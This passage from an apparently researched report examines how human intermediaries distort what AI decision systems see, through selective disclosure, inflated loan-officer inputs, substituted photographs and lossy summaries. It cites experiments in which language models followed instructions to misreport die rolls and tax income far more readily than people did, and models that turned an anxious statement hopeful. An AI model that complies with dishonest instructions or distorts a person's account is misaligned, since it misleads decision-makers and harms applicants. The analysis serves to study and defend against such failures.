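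The threshold falls as documents become more common. If 90% of applicants have one, caseworkers withhold only those worth less than 0.24, and if 99% do, only those worth less than 0.09. A deployer that knows a document almost always exists is therefore close to the situation in Grossman's apple example.

Even this result requires the system to infer what a missing document means. Suppose it instead rates every file without a document at 0.5, as if nobody ever withheld anything. Caseworkers then withhold the document for any file worth less than 0.5. The files without a document are then worth 0.42 on average, so the system overrates them by 0.08.

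Disclosure costs have a similar effect. Smith also covers senders who must pay to disclose, for example to have the information certified. If the document always exists but sending it costs the equivalent of 0.1, a sender will withhold anything worth less than 0.2. The withheld documents are then worth 0.1 on average, which is also what a sender would be left with after paying to send one worth 0.2. A fee for a medical report could therefore keep moderately useful evidence out of a file even if nobody intends to mislead.

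Real senders reveal more bad news than these theories predict, at least in business. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found in 2020 that such models could not explain how often managers issue gloomy forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they stay quiet. A caseworker who sends hundreds of files a year could have similar reasons to be open, but an AI system that sees each file separately cannot learn which caseworkers to trust.

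### Choosing which facts to find out

A mediator can influence a decision by choosing what to investigate, even if they hide nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) shows how large this influence can be, using the example of a prosecutor who must report the full result of every investigation to a judge. The example also applies to benefit claims.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 claims are valid, and that the AI system approves any claim whose posterior probability of being valid is at least 0.5. With no further information, it refuses all 100. With perfect information, it approves the 30 valid ones. A mediator who wants as many approvals as possible can do better by choosing a lenient check that all 30 valid claims pass, along with 30 of the 70 invalid ones. Half of the 60 claims that pass are valid, so each has a posterior probability of exactly 0.5 and the system approves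 all 60.

The AI system reasoned correctly, and the mediator did not lie. The approach works because the system approves any claim that has at least a 0.5 probability of being valid. A perfect check would raise that probability to 1 for the valid claims, which is more than approval requires. The lenient check also passes some invalid claims, which lowers the probability for all passing claims to 0.5, but the system still approves them. The 40 claims that fail are certainly invalid, but the system would have refused them anyway.

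In this example, the largest share of claims a mediator can get approved is the prior divided by the threshold, which is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. For the hardship fund, where 40% of applicants meet the test and the threshold is 0.60, the maximum is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 67%. A higher threshold would reduce the maximum.

The deployer gains nothing from the lenient check. The system gets 70 of the 100 claims right, the same number as if it refused everyone. Its 30 mistakes used to be wrongful refusals and are now wrongful approvals. If the city thinks that refusing someone in need is worse than paying someone who is not, it may prefer the new mistakes, but then 0.5 was already the wrong threshold.

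Kamenica and Gentzkow make strong assumptions about the sender, who here is the mediator. They assume that the sender can design any investigation, commits to it before seeing the result, and then reports what it finds. A caseworker who can quietly drop an unhelpful result has not made that commitment, and a receiver who knows this should be more sceptical. A company that designs the form through which complaints about it reach an AI system comes closer to meeting the assumptions, because the form fixes the questions in advance and the software forwards every answer.

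A fixed approval threshold in an AI system helps such a mediator, especially if the deployer publishes the threshold. It is less clear that a language model would correctly weigh the result of a lenient check. If it treated every pass as strong evidence, the mediator could get more than 60 claims approved by using an even more lenient check.

### When the mediator can write anything

Much of what caseworkers write, such as "the applicant seemed desperate", is impossible to check. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it carries no expense or penalty and the receiver can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982. A simple case shows why some information gets through even though the sender could say anything.

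Suppose an applicant's need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the caseworker knows what it is. The AI system sets a payment on the same scale, and its only objective is to get as close as possible to the need. The caseworker's only aim is for the payment to be as close as possible to 0.1 above the need.

The caseworker can't simply report the number. If the system believed it, they would add 0.1. If the system subtracted 0.1 to compensate, they would add 0.2, and so on. But they can report a broad category, such as "low need" or "high need". Let x be the point where the categories meet. The system pays the midpoint of whichever category it hears, which is x/2 for low need and (1 + x)/2 for high need. A caseworker whose client's need is exactly x must be indifferent between the two payments, so the payment they want has to lie halfway between them:

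x + 0.1 = ½ × (x/2 + (1 + x)/2) = ¼ + x/2

This gives x = 0.3. The system pays 0.15 for low need and 0.65 for high need. If a caseworker's client has a need of 0.25, the caseworker wants a payment of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the caseworker truthfully reports low need. Reporting high need would get the client far more than even the caseworker thinks is right.

With a bias of 0.1, three categories are impossible, because each has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it and the scale would have to be at least 1.2 long. If the bias is 0.25 or more, even two categories are impossible, and the system should ignore what the caseworker says about need.

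An AI system can reason this way only if it knows how biased the mediator is. Prompts rarely include this information, and two caseworkers in the same office may be biased in opposite directions. A system that accepted every report as accurate would pay 0.1 too much each time, as the caseworker wants.

Most mediators are somewhere between Grossman's seller, who can't lie at all, and a sender who can lie without consequence. They can exaggerate, but they may feel guilty or get into trouble for it. The economist Navin Kartik has analysed this intermediate case and concluded that senders will inflate their reports and receivers will expect this and adjust for it. Banks have provided data to test this.

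### Loan officers and the cut-off score

Banks are a good place to look for mediators who tailor inputs to get the decision they want, because banks later learn which loans defaulted. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010.

Loan officers typed in figures such as the customer's income, costs, assets and debts. Software combined these with credit records and other data into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and rejected any application that missed the cut-off. Officers couldn't overrule the software, but they could change the figures and ask for a new rating. Their bonus could reach 25% of their fixed salary and depended on the volume and terms of their loans, but not on whether customers repaid.

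In May 2009, one officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, which failed the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and lowered the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then turned the application down and changed the debts to €19,000, which failed again, before going back to €10,000 and booking the loan.

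Officers requested 1.83 ratings per application on average. The bank's official records kept only the last rating. A separate risk-management system stored every rating, but officers generally did not know this.

When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, it left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications with a first rating of 12, which would previously have passed, now failed. Officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts at these applications than before. The number of attempts barely changed for applications that already passed at 11 or better.

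Some of the extra attempts may have corrected typing errors, but if all of them had, loans with many attempts should have been no riskier than others with the same final rating. Among loans with a final rating of 11 after the change, 10.11% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.83% of those with one or two. The gap was statistically significant only at the cut-off, where an officer had most to gain from a better rating. Berg and colleagues also found that the first rating predicted default, while the later improvement added no useful information. Defaults were also more common when the officer had spent less time on each attempt.

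Officers' reductions to customers' recorded debts and costs were associated with more defaults. Berg and colleagues point out that an officer needs documents to add income or assets, but can lower a customer's recorded debts by leaving some out. The bank filed paperwork such as salary certificates and checked a random sample, but a salary certificate doesn't reveal a missing debt. Leaving a debt off a list is selection, but because the form asked for a total, the omission made the figure false.

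Officers made fewer attempts for customers who already had an account or a loan with the bank. More of these customers' ratings came from data that officers couldn't edit, such as account activity.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the later journal version, reports that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

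### When a reviewer expects exaggeration

The software at that bank accepted whatever the officers typed. At other banks, a person receives the officer's assessment and can change it. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. The loan officer rated each firm from below to above average on seven questions, including one about the quality of its management. Software combined the answers with financial data into a rating from 1 to 8, this time with 8 as the best. The officer could override the result by giving a written reason. In 77% of cases, the rating then needed approval from a credit officer, whose career did not depend on the volume of lending.

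Loan officers knew in advance which ratings needed approval, and they proposed better ratings in those cases. About one in five of these ratings was a notch higher than it would otherwise have been. Credit officers reversed only about one in eight of the inflated ratings.

The credit officers reversed about one in six overrides, which are easy to spot, but did not significantly correct ratings that loan officers had raised through their answers to the seven questions. More experienced loan officers inflated those answers instead of using overrides. Brown and colleagues conclude that requiring approval did not make the ratings more informative.

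A weakness in that part of the evidence is that several of the banks required approval for nearly all ratings or for almost none, so much of the comparison is between banks that may differ in other ways. Only one bank had large numbers of both ratings that needed approval and ratings that didn't. The effect there was about half as large and not statistically significant, unless the analysis left out the loan officers' experience and gender. Brown and colleagues explain that experience largely determined who needed approval at this bank, which makes their effects hard to separate.

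Senders inflate and receivers discount, as Kartik's theory predicts. But a receiver who applied the theory fully would discount every part of the report that the sender could inflate, not only the conspicuous part. An AI system that looks for obvious exaggeration in a caseworker's note could likewise miss subtler exaggeration, and caseworkers who use it every day would have time to discover this.

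### Poverty scores and substitute photographs

The loan officers had to experiment to find out which figures would produce a pass, but officials in Colombia could see this in advance. Colombia's government used a household survey called Sisbén to calculate a poverty score, and households that scored below a cut-off qualified for social programmes. Local authorities carried out the interviews. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that after local officials received the formula, the number of scores just on the eligible side of the cut-off jumped sharply, which had not been the case before. The jump was larger in places where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some politicians were using eligibility to win votes.

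Some of those extra beneficiaries may well have been poor, since a family scoring just above the cut-off can still need help. The jump in the distribution shows that the score no longer measured poverty in the same way for everybody near the line, but it doesn't show whether officials chose families who deserved help or families who were useful to them.

Police officers can also influence the result of a face recognition search by choosing which photograph to use. The software compares an image of an unknown person with a database and returns a list of the faces most like it. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school, describes a New York case from 2017. A camera had filmed a man who appeared to be stealing beer from a shop, but the image was too poor for the software to find a useful match. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody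 Harrelson, so the police searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked a man from the resulting list and arrested him.

Garvie also describes police editing images before a search, for example by pasting a closed mouth from another photograph over an open one. The software then compares the edited picture with people in the database, and anyone whose mouth resembles the pasted one may get a higher similarity score because of a feature the camera never recorded. An officer who sees only the list of matches can't tell which part of the resemblance came from the suspect.

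The detective in the Harrelson case may have believed that the substitute would help. But the search still depended on the detective's opinion that two men looked alike, which the software could not check.

### Choosing dishonest training data

A loan officer who types in a false figure knows what the lie is, but other systems let people get a dishonest result without specifying the lie. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes cheating more common.

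Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so claiming a six for a roll of one earned five cents extra. In one group, participants reported the rolls themselves. In the others, they instructed a machine to report for them by giving it rules, choosing its training data, or setting it a goal.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants | Participants who cheated |
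|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% | 5% |
| A machine with rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% | About 25% |
| A machine with training data | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | About 85% |

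A second experiment let participants choose whether to use the machine at all. About half did, and their cheating rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out what to report, without having to state the lie in a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". This explanation does not account for all the results in the table, because stating explicit rules also led to more cheating than reporting in person, which the researchers had not expected.

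Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so even someone who cheated as much as possible earned only 25 cents more than an honest participant. The cheating also harmed nobody in particular. People might behave better when a real applicant could suffer, or worse when their bonus depends on the result.

The participants were also instructing a machine, not describing a case to it. Those who chose training data came closest to a caseworker's position, because they got the result they wanted by picking examples, without stating anything false. If the same psychology applies to case files, a caseworker who would never write "wages of €900" might still leave out the sister's letter and let the AI system draw the wrong conclusion. This would not settle whether the omission deserves less blame than the false statement.

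### From scoring formulas to language models

Most of the systems in this evidence are far simpler than a language model. The European bank's software added up five partial scores and converted the sum into a probability of default. Colombia's poverty score was a fixed formula. The machines in the die-roll experiments were short programs. Köbis and colleagues describe how the machine with a goal started from the true total of 35 and adjusted individual rolls until the total reached a target between 35 and 60, set by the dial.

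With a formula like the bank's, a mediator can predict the direction of a change. For example, lower debts never make the rating worse. Manipulation is harder to plan with a language model, because there is no short formula that a caseworker could study and an additional sentence may change how the model processes the rest of the page.

A caseworker can still experiment by submitting a page, reading the result, changing a phrase and submitting it again, as the loan officers did. Language models may make this easier because their output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a borderline application passes in 20% of runs. A caseworker who submits the same page five times has a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). If the office keeps only the last result, as the bank's official records did, nobody will see the earlier attempts.

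Unlike the bank's formula, a language model may detect a contradiction between a note that gives a customer's debts as €10,000 and an attached statement that shows €23,000. But the statement has to be in the input, and a mediator who wants the loan approved has a reason to leave it out. Even when the input included evidence for both sides, the models in Xu's results often gave a one-sided verdict.

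The human incentives carry over more directly. The loan officers changed their entries because a pass earned them money, and that incentive does not depend on how the software calculates the rating. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* described much the same behaviour among caseworkers who had no bonus to earn but wanted to help a foster family.

People can also use language models to cheat for them. In later experiments, Köbis and colleagues asked participants to write instructions in ordinary language for a human or a machine that would report die rolls for them. Participants described about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, while human raters put the share at 40%. Participants were about as likely to ask a human to cheat as a machine. But when told to cheat as much as possible, the language models obeyed about 95%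 of the time, while people obeyed about 40% of the time, even though they earned more if they did.

A similar experiment involved reporting income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. The rate of full cheating was about 25% for people and 60% for the models. Köbis and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

The researchers also tried adding warnings to the prompt. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, and it worked best at the end of the participant's own instructions. A deployer could add a similar ban to the prompt for a model that helps caseworkers write their notes. This might stop the model from recording a loan as wages when a caseworker asks it to. It would help much less if a caseworker never showed the model the sister's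 letter, because the model could then accurately summarize everything it had received.

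## Compression loss: what a summary removes

A caseworker with no preferred outcome can still cause a wrong decision by shortening the file. Suppose two people apply for income support. One earned €1,800 every month of the past year. The other earned €2,400 a month for eight months and then €600 a month for four. Each earned €21,600 over the year, so "average monthly income €1,800" is true of both.

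If the benefit goes to people who earned less than €22,000 over the year, the average is enough to decide eligibility. If it goes to people with three consecutive months below €1,000, the second applicant qualifies and the first doesn't. Their notes are identical, so an AI system that treats identical notes alike will decide one of the two cases wrongly.

This is *compression loss*, where a decision gets worse because a summary dropped something the decision depended on. Whether a summary causes this loss therefore depends on the rule as well as the text. The summary's length is a poor guide, since a full page on the second applicant's career could leave out the bad months, which can be reported in four words ("four months at €600").

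Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, likewise judge a summary by whether it changes the decision. They had a language model cut 300 sections of quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from large American companies, to about 4% or 5% of their length. Two other models then read the original or the summary and chose a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company. The summary changed that choice for 31.5% of the report sections and 24.9% of the calls. The models' answers also vary when they reread the same text, but a second reading of the original changed the choice for only 7.0% of the report sections and 5.7% of the calls.

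The summaries mostly kept the headline results and dropped the caveats, comparisons and offsetting figures needed to interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues then added the missing context back to the summaries that had changed a decision. This restored the original decision in 37% of the report cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. Missing context was therefore an important cause of the changes, though probably not the only one.

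Nobody established which of these investment views were right, so a changed decision was not necessarily worse. A model might misread a long report and do better with the summary.

### Why a better system cannot repair a bad summary

Let X be the facts of a case, S the summary and A the AI system's answer. If the system learns about the case only from the summary, information flows along a chain, X → S → A. The *data processing inequality* says that

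I(X;A) ≤ I(X;S)

Here I(X;S) is the *mutual information* between the facts and the summary, which measures how much the summary reveals about the facts on average. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The AI system's output can't reveal more about the case than the summary did.

Suppose half of the applicants who average €1,800 have steady earnings and half have the four bad months. The monthly figures provide one bit of information about which pattern an applicant has. The average provides none, so neither can the system's answer, however capable the system is. General knowledge, such as the fact that building workers often have lean winters, doesn't help because it applies equally to two applicants with the same note. As *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains, processing can make data easier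 to use but can't create information that the data lack.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a version of this result for decisions. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives the easy half of the argument. Someone with the full record can always write the summary themselves and then decide as they would have with the summary alone. An ideal decider therefore never does better with the summary than with the record.

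The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if one source is at least as useful as another for *every* possible decision, someone could produce the second from the first by removing detail or adding noise, without looking at the case again. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also defines "more informative" as usefulness for all decisions. Two summaries of the same file often can't be ranked this way, because each serves a different rule better.

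The number of bits a summary can hold doesn't determine which information it should keep. In an example adapted from Rauh and colleagues, a benefits office can offer each of eight applicants a grant or a loan. A grant would help three of them, a loan would help two, and neither would help the other three. The office sees only a summary that sorts the applicants into two groups.

| | First group | Second group | People the office can help | Information per applicant |
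|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 2 grant, 2 neither | 1 grant, 2 loan, 1 neither | 4 | 0.31 bits |
| Summary B | 1 grant, 3 neither | 2 grant, 2 loan | 3 | 0.66 bits |

With summary A, the office offers the first group grants and the second group loans, and helps two people in each group. With summary B, it helps one person in the first group and two in the second. Summary B contains twice as much information, but much of it is about people the office can't help anyway.

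### Sufficient summaries

A *sufficient summary* supports a given decision as well as the full source record does. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) states a condition for LLM judges that also works for case notes: two situations may share a description only if they call for the same verdict. "Longest run of months below €1,000: four" meets this condition under the three-month rule. The average fails it, because two people who should get different decisions have the same average.

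A summary can change the system's probability estimate without changing its decision. Suppose Rosa Lind's full file would give her a 0.90 probability of meeting the hardship test and the caseworker's page gives 0.70. The fund pays at 0.60, so she gets the money either way. If the city later raised the threshold to 0.75, she would get the grant with the full file but not with the caseworker's page. Lee and colleagues also measured these shifts in probability. When models read summaries of quarterly reports, an average of about 15 percentage points of probability moved from one investment view to another, compared with 5 points when they reread the original.

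A summary can also stop being sufficient when the rule changes. If the limit for the three-month rule fell from €1,000 to €700, a caseworker could still apply the rule using the twelve monthly figures, but not using the summary "four months below €1,000". Notes written for one purpose and reused for another have the same weakness. Rotterdam's caseworkers could hardly have written comments sufficient for the fraud algorithm, because their manual didn't mention that the algorithm used them.

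Some tests have no fixed list of relevant facts. An official deciding whether a case is "exceptional" may not know what makes it so until they have read the file, so a mediator who summarizes it beforehand has to guess which facts will matter. This is a problem even when the mediator's interests match the system's. When they differ, the mediator may also be vague on purpose, as when a caseworker reports only "high need".

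### When a shorter file works better

Blackwell's result assumes an ideal decider, but real AI systems overlook things in long files. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) developed a measure of information that accounts for the reader's limits. Under this measure, processing can create information, contrary to the data processing inequality. For example, a year of bank transactions shows in how many months an applicant earned less than €1,000, but a reader who can't pick out the wages and add them up learns more from a caseworker's one-line count.

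Jev, a model that returns a decision in one pass without writing out intermediate steps, has trouble working out what several log entries imply together when similar entries surround them. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports that Jev answered correctly in all 30 test conditions when the log included a correct one-line summary of the current state, so that Jev did not have to infer it.

Jev was much worse at detecting a bad summary, even when it also had the log. When asked directly, it accepted 91% of correct summaries but rejected only 62% of out-of-date ones. If the summary had missed one of two updates in a long log, Jev rejected it at most 7% of the time. A model that needs a summary because it can't do the calculation itself also can't check whether the summary is right. Qwen3.8-27B, which could reason step by step before answering, rejected 95% of the out-of-date summaries.

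In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025), short summaries were also enough for GPT-4o, by now an old model, to judge whether a text was relevant to a search query. With summaries of about 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it agreed with human assessors as often as it did with the full texts, or very slightly more often. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was erratic. On one set of texts, it judged 30% irrelevant from the 80-token summaries, 63% from 120-token summaries and 54% from the full texts.

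GPT-4o's result is probably due partly to the task. A text's relevance to a query depends largely on its main subject, which a summary usually keeps. But eligibility for a benefit may depend on a date in one letter, which a summary might omit.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much material a model needs. In one experiment, three LLM judges classified 1,100 claims as supported or unsupported. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 with the claim alone, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with the source document. Guessing would score 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

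The judges did not need all of the source, though. In a test on 166 answers, the researchers gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each statement it was checking, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, and raised slightly more false alarms. When it got the other 89% instead, false alarms nearly tripled. This is good evidence that most of a file can be cut if whoever shortens it knows what the system will need to check.

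Kumar and colleagues also asked two models to answer 500 questions with different amounts of background material. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Material in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.446 |
| Material for a different question | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| A random half of the right material | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| All of the right material | 0.926 | 0.948 |

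Models given a random half of the material achieved about three quarters of the improvement they showed with all of it, but they made three to four times as many mistakes. A mediator would do better than random selection by recognising the important sentences, and worse by consistently dropping them.

Irrelevant material was worse than none when it replaced the right material. Adding three irrelevant documents to the complete material changed accuracy little. In a separate test with an LLM judge, burying the source among up to ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Distraction did some harm in these experiments, but much less than leaving out something the model needed. Files in a benefit office can be far longer and more repetitive than these documents, so the balance may differ there.

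Paraphrasing a text to shorten it carries a separate risk. On one summarisation test, a judge's accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665 when it first restated the source in its own words, even though its restatements were largely faithful. In the 11% test, by contrast, the selected sentences were copied directly from the source. A caseworker who has to shorten a file may therefore do better to copy out the decisive lines than to paraphrase the whole file.

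A summary can cause errors even when the full record is attached. In another experiment, a judge checked sentences from news summaries against the original article and wrongly rejected 31% of the correct ones. When the researchers placed a second, equally correct summary beside the article, the judge rejected 70%. Kumar and colleagues think it treated statements missing from the second summary as unsupported, although the article supported them. The incomplete amendment record in Shah and colleagues' tests had a similar effect. On questions with only one right answer, however, adding that answer improved the judge's accuracy.

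Much of this evidence comes from single runs. The researchers wrote down 81 predictions based on their theory and then tested them. Only 32 met the standard set in advance, so the measurements are more useful than the theory.

### Inferences that arrive as facts

A mediator can also shorten a file by replacing evidence with a conclusion. March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, called this *uncertainty absorption*. The receiver gets the conclusion without the evidence or any sign of doubt, and treats it as fact.

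Suppose Lind's caseworker thinks it 70% likely that her hours will stay at 20 for the coming month, and 70% likely that she has to repay the €900, since a sister might call a gift a loan as a favour. The caseworker writes, "Hours reduced to 20. The €900 is a loan." If Lind meets the test only when both inferences are true, and they are independent, the probability that she meets it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below the fund's threshold of 0.60. But the summary omits the caseworker's doubts, so the AI system may well put the probability close to 1 and recommend payment. If it did this in 100 such cases, the city would pay about 51 people who did not qualify.

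The mistake is easy to miss because each inference is above the threshold on its own. A third inference of the same quality would lower the joint probability to 0.34. If the inferences are not independent, the joint probability of two can range from 0.40, when they are never both false, to 0.70, when they are always true or false together. The system can't determine from the note which figure applies, because nothing in the note marks them as inferences.

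Passing on conclusions is often sensible. A doctor who writes "broken wrist" instead of attaching an X-ray supplies a judgment that a benefit system may be unable to make. If the doctor is unsure, the system also needs to know that, and the doctor can convey it in one word, such as "probably".

The effect grows when several people handle a report in turn. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) cites a retrospective by the research organisation RAND on the 2002 American intelligence estimate about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The retrospective found that the executive summary had dropped several qualifiers from the full report, and that people treated the conclusions as increasingly definite as the draft moved up the chain of command.

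### Why people leave out the doubt

In experiments by Graeber and colleagues with more than 5,000 people, participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. The forecasts predicted either a rise or a fall, and only some sounded reliable, for example because the speaker was confident and cited good evidence. To encourage faithful retelling, the researchers paid participants more if their message changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did. Other people then heard either an original forecast or a retelling.

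After one retelling, listeners' beliefs about what the forecast predicted were 34% less sensitive to the original, and their beliefs about its reliability were 91% less sensitive. People who heard the originals changed their views twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while people who heard the retellings changed theirs by about the same amount after either.

Only about a third of the retellings mentioned reliability. They were half as long as the originals on average, but lack of room doesn't explain the omission. Among the longest tenth, which were about as long as the originals, fewer than 30% mentioned it. The speakers could report how reliable the forecast was when asked afterwards, and they didn't think it unimportant, but it didn't come to mind while they were talking. When the recording screen reminded them to pass on both the prediction and its reliability,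 the gap between the loss of the prediction and the loss of its reliability disappeared.

These participants were speaking from memory about economic forecasts. A caseworker who writes with the file open should find it easier to include doubts, but may still leave them out if the request doesn't ask for them. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that people who ask for information almost never ask how reliable it is. A form with a box for "income" but none for "how do you know?" leaves out the same question. For hospitals, the researchers cite only anecdotal reports that doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift tend to leave out how certain a diagnosis is.

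### What else goes missing

Summaries tend to lose several things, including doubt. The table uses Lind's file, with the added assumption that her caseworker also looked for savings and found none.

| What is lost | In the file | In a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | "May get more hours in the autumn." | "Hours will rise in the autumn." |
| Negative findings | "Checked for savings and found none." | Nothing |
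| Sources | "Her sister calls the €900 a loan." | "The €900 is a loan." |
| Timing | "Hours fell from 36 to 20 in March." | "Works 20 hours a week." |
| Minority evidence | Most documents suggest hardship, but one shows a deposit. | "The documents show hardship." |

Psychologists have long studied such losses with retelling chains, in which each participant retells what the previous one said. Salmen (2021) traces the method to Frederic Bartlett's 1932 work and applies it to statements of probability. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) replaced the people with copies of a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. Each copy received the previous copy's text and was told to share the important parts with the next. The researchers ran each 100-step chain 100 times.

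The first of their five studies used a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries, containing 26 facts that the researchers could track. By the end, the text had shrunk to about 50 words and 8.8 of the facts remained on average. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, and dates survived 35% of the time. Quotations, hedges, percentages and durations survived less than 25% of the time and typically vanished within one to three steps.

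A councilman in the article had voted against the plan, arguing that it would probably run over budget. Only 1% of the people who read a final version could identify him. The summary had lost both the source and his minority view, so a reader could easily have assumed that nobody objected.

In one study of disagreement, the final versions of a text that set out three perspectives on data privacy retained fewer than one of them on average, and only 59% still acknowledged that the choice involved trade-offs. In another, which used texts with four competing arguments about a policy, 25% of the content of the more persuasive arguments survived, compared with 14% for the less persuasive ones. When a text contained only one argument, its strength made little difference. Arguments for and against the policies survived about equally. But a valid point that most people find unexciting, such as a technical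 reason why a bank deposit doesn't count as income, may disappear because the file also contains more engaging ones.

Lee and colleagues cite earlier research with similar findings. Lei and colleagues found in 2024 that summaries of opinions can amplify the majority view and weaken the minority one. Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that language models' summaries of scientific studies often leave out details that limit the conclusions.

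Neither the forecasts nor the library article tested whether summaries keep negative findings. They probably often don't, since people may not write these findings down in the first place. The loss is also unusually hard to detect, because a page that omits "checked for savings and found none" looks the same as a page by a caseworker who never checked.

### Human and machine summarisers

In both the human and machine experiments, retellings moved toward a middle level of certainty, whereas the intelligence estimate came to sound more certain. The second study in *Lost Before Translation* used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, written to range from very hesitant to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. In the forecast experiments, retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable to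 listeners and reliable ones less so, while the average didn't change.

A summary can make strong and weak evidence look alike to an AI system that decides claims. An applicant with a signed loan agreement then loses some of its benefit, while one who only vaguely remembers the loan gains.

It is hard to tell whether people or machines lose more, because the human experiments had one spoken retelling, whereas the machine chains had 100 written ones with an explicit instruction to share only what was important. Ghafouri and Ferrara had no human chains for comparison. Even so, about half of the hedges in the library article were gone after a single machine retelling, which suggests that the model did not do much better than the people who left out information about reliability.

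Reminders seem to help both human speakers and summarising models. A line on the screen closed the gap for the speakers. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to keep the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point, the share of decisions that changed fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for the reports. It fell only from 24.9% to 22.1% for the calls, where the summaries had already kept most of the context.

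The intended reader can also affect what a machine summary contains. In the last of the five studies, posts by someone anxious about a new job still read as anxious after 100 steps in 96% of runs. When the researchers then told the model to share the text with a human reader, only 27% still read as anxious after that one step, and most had become hopeful. If a model did this to a frightened applicant's statement, the officer reviewing the case could read a more cheerful account than the one the decision system received.

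Readers may not object to what a summary leaves out. People who read the final versions of the library article answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for those who read the original, and they rated the shorter text as less informative. But readers of the sweetener texts found the machine's versions more credible and trustworthy than the originals, whether the original was hesitant or assertive. Lind might notice that her page no longer mentions when her hours fell, but an officer who has never seen the payslips has nothing to compare the page with.

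If an office replaces its caseworkers' summaries with a single model's, the errors can all lean the same way. When thirty caseworkers lean in different directions, their errors partly cancel across the office's files, although they still affect individual applicants. Lee and colleagues compared four summarising models and found that some made investment decisions more bearish and others made them more bullish.

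## Users who do not know which facts matter

A caseworker who shortens Rosa Lind's file has at least read the hardship fund's rules. If Lind typed her own application and didn't know that a loan counts differently from income, she could leave out the decisive fact without being careless or dishonest, and nothing in the application would show that it was missing.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. The same message could come from someone who also has weakness on one side of their body and needs emergency care, or from someone who skipped a meal, soon recovered and has no other warning signs, for whom brief advice might be enough. *CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said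 a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults that tested whether chatbots help people judge medical problems.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They agreed on which of five options the patient in each scenario should choose, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that the patient should consider. The scenarios also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

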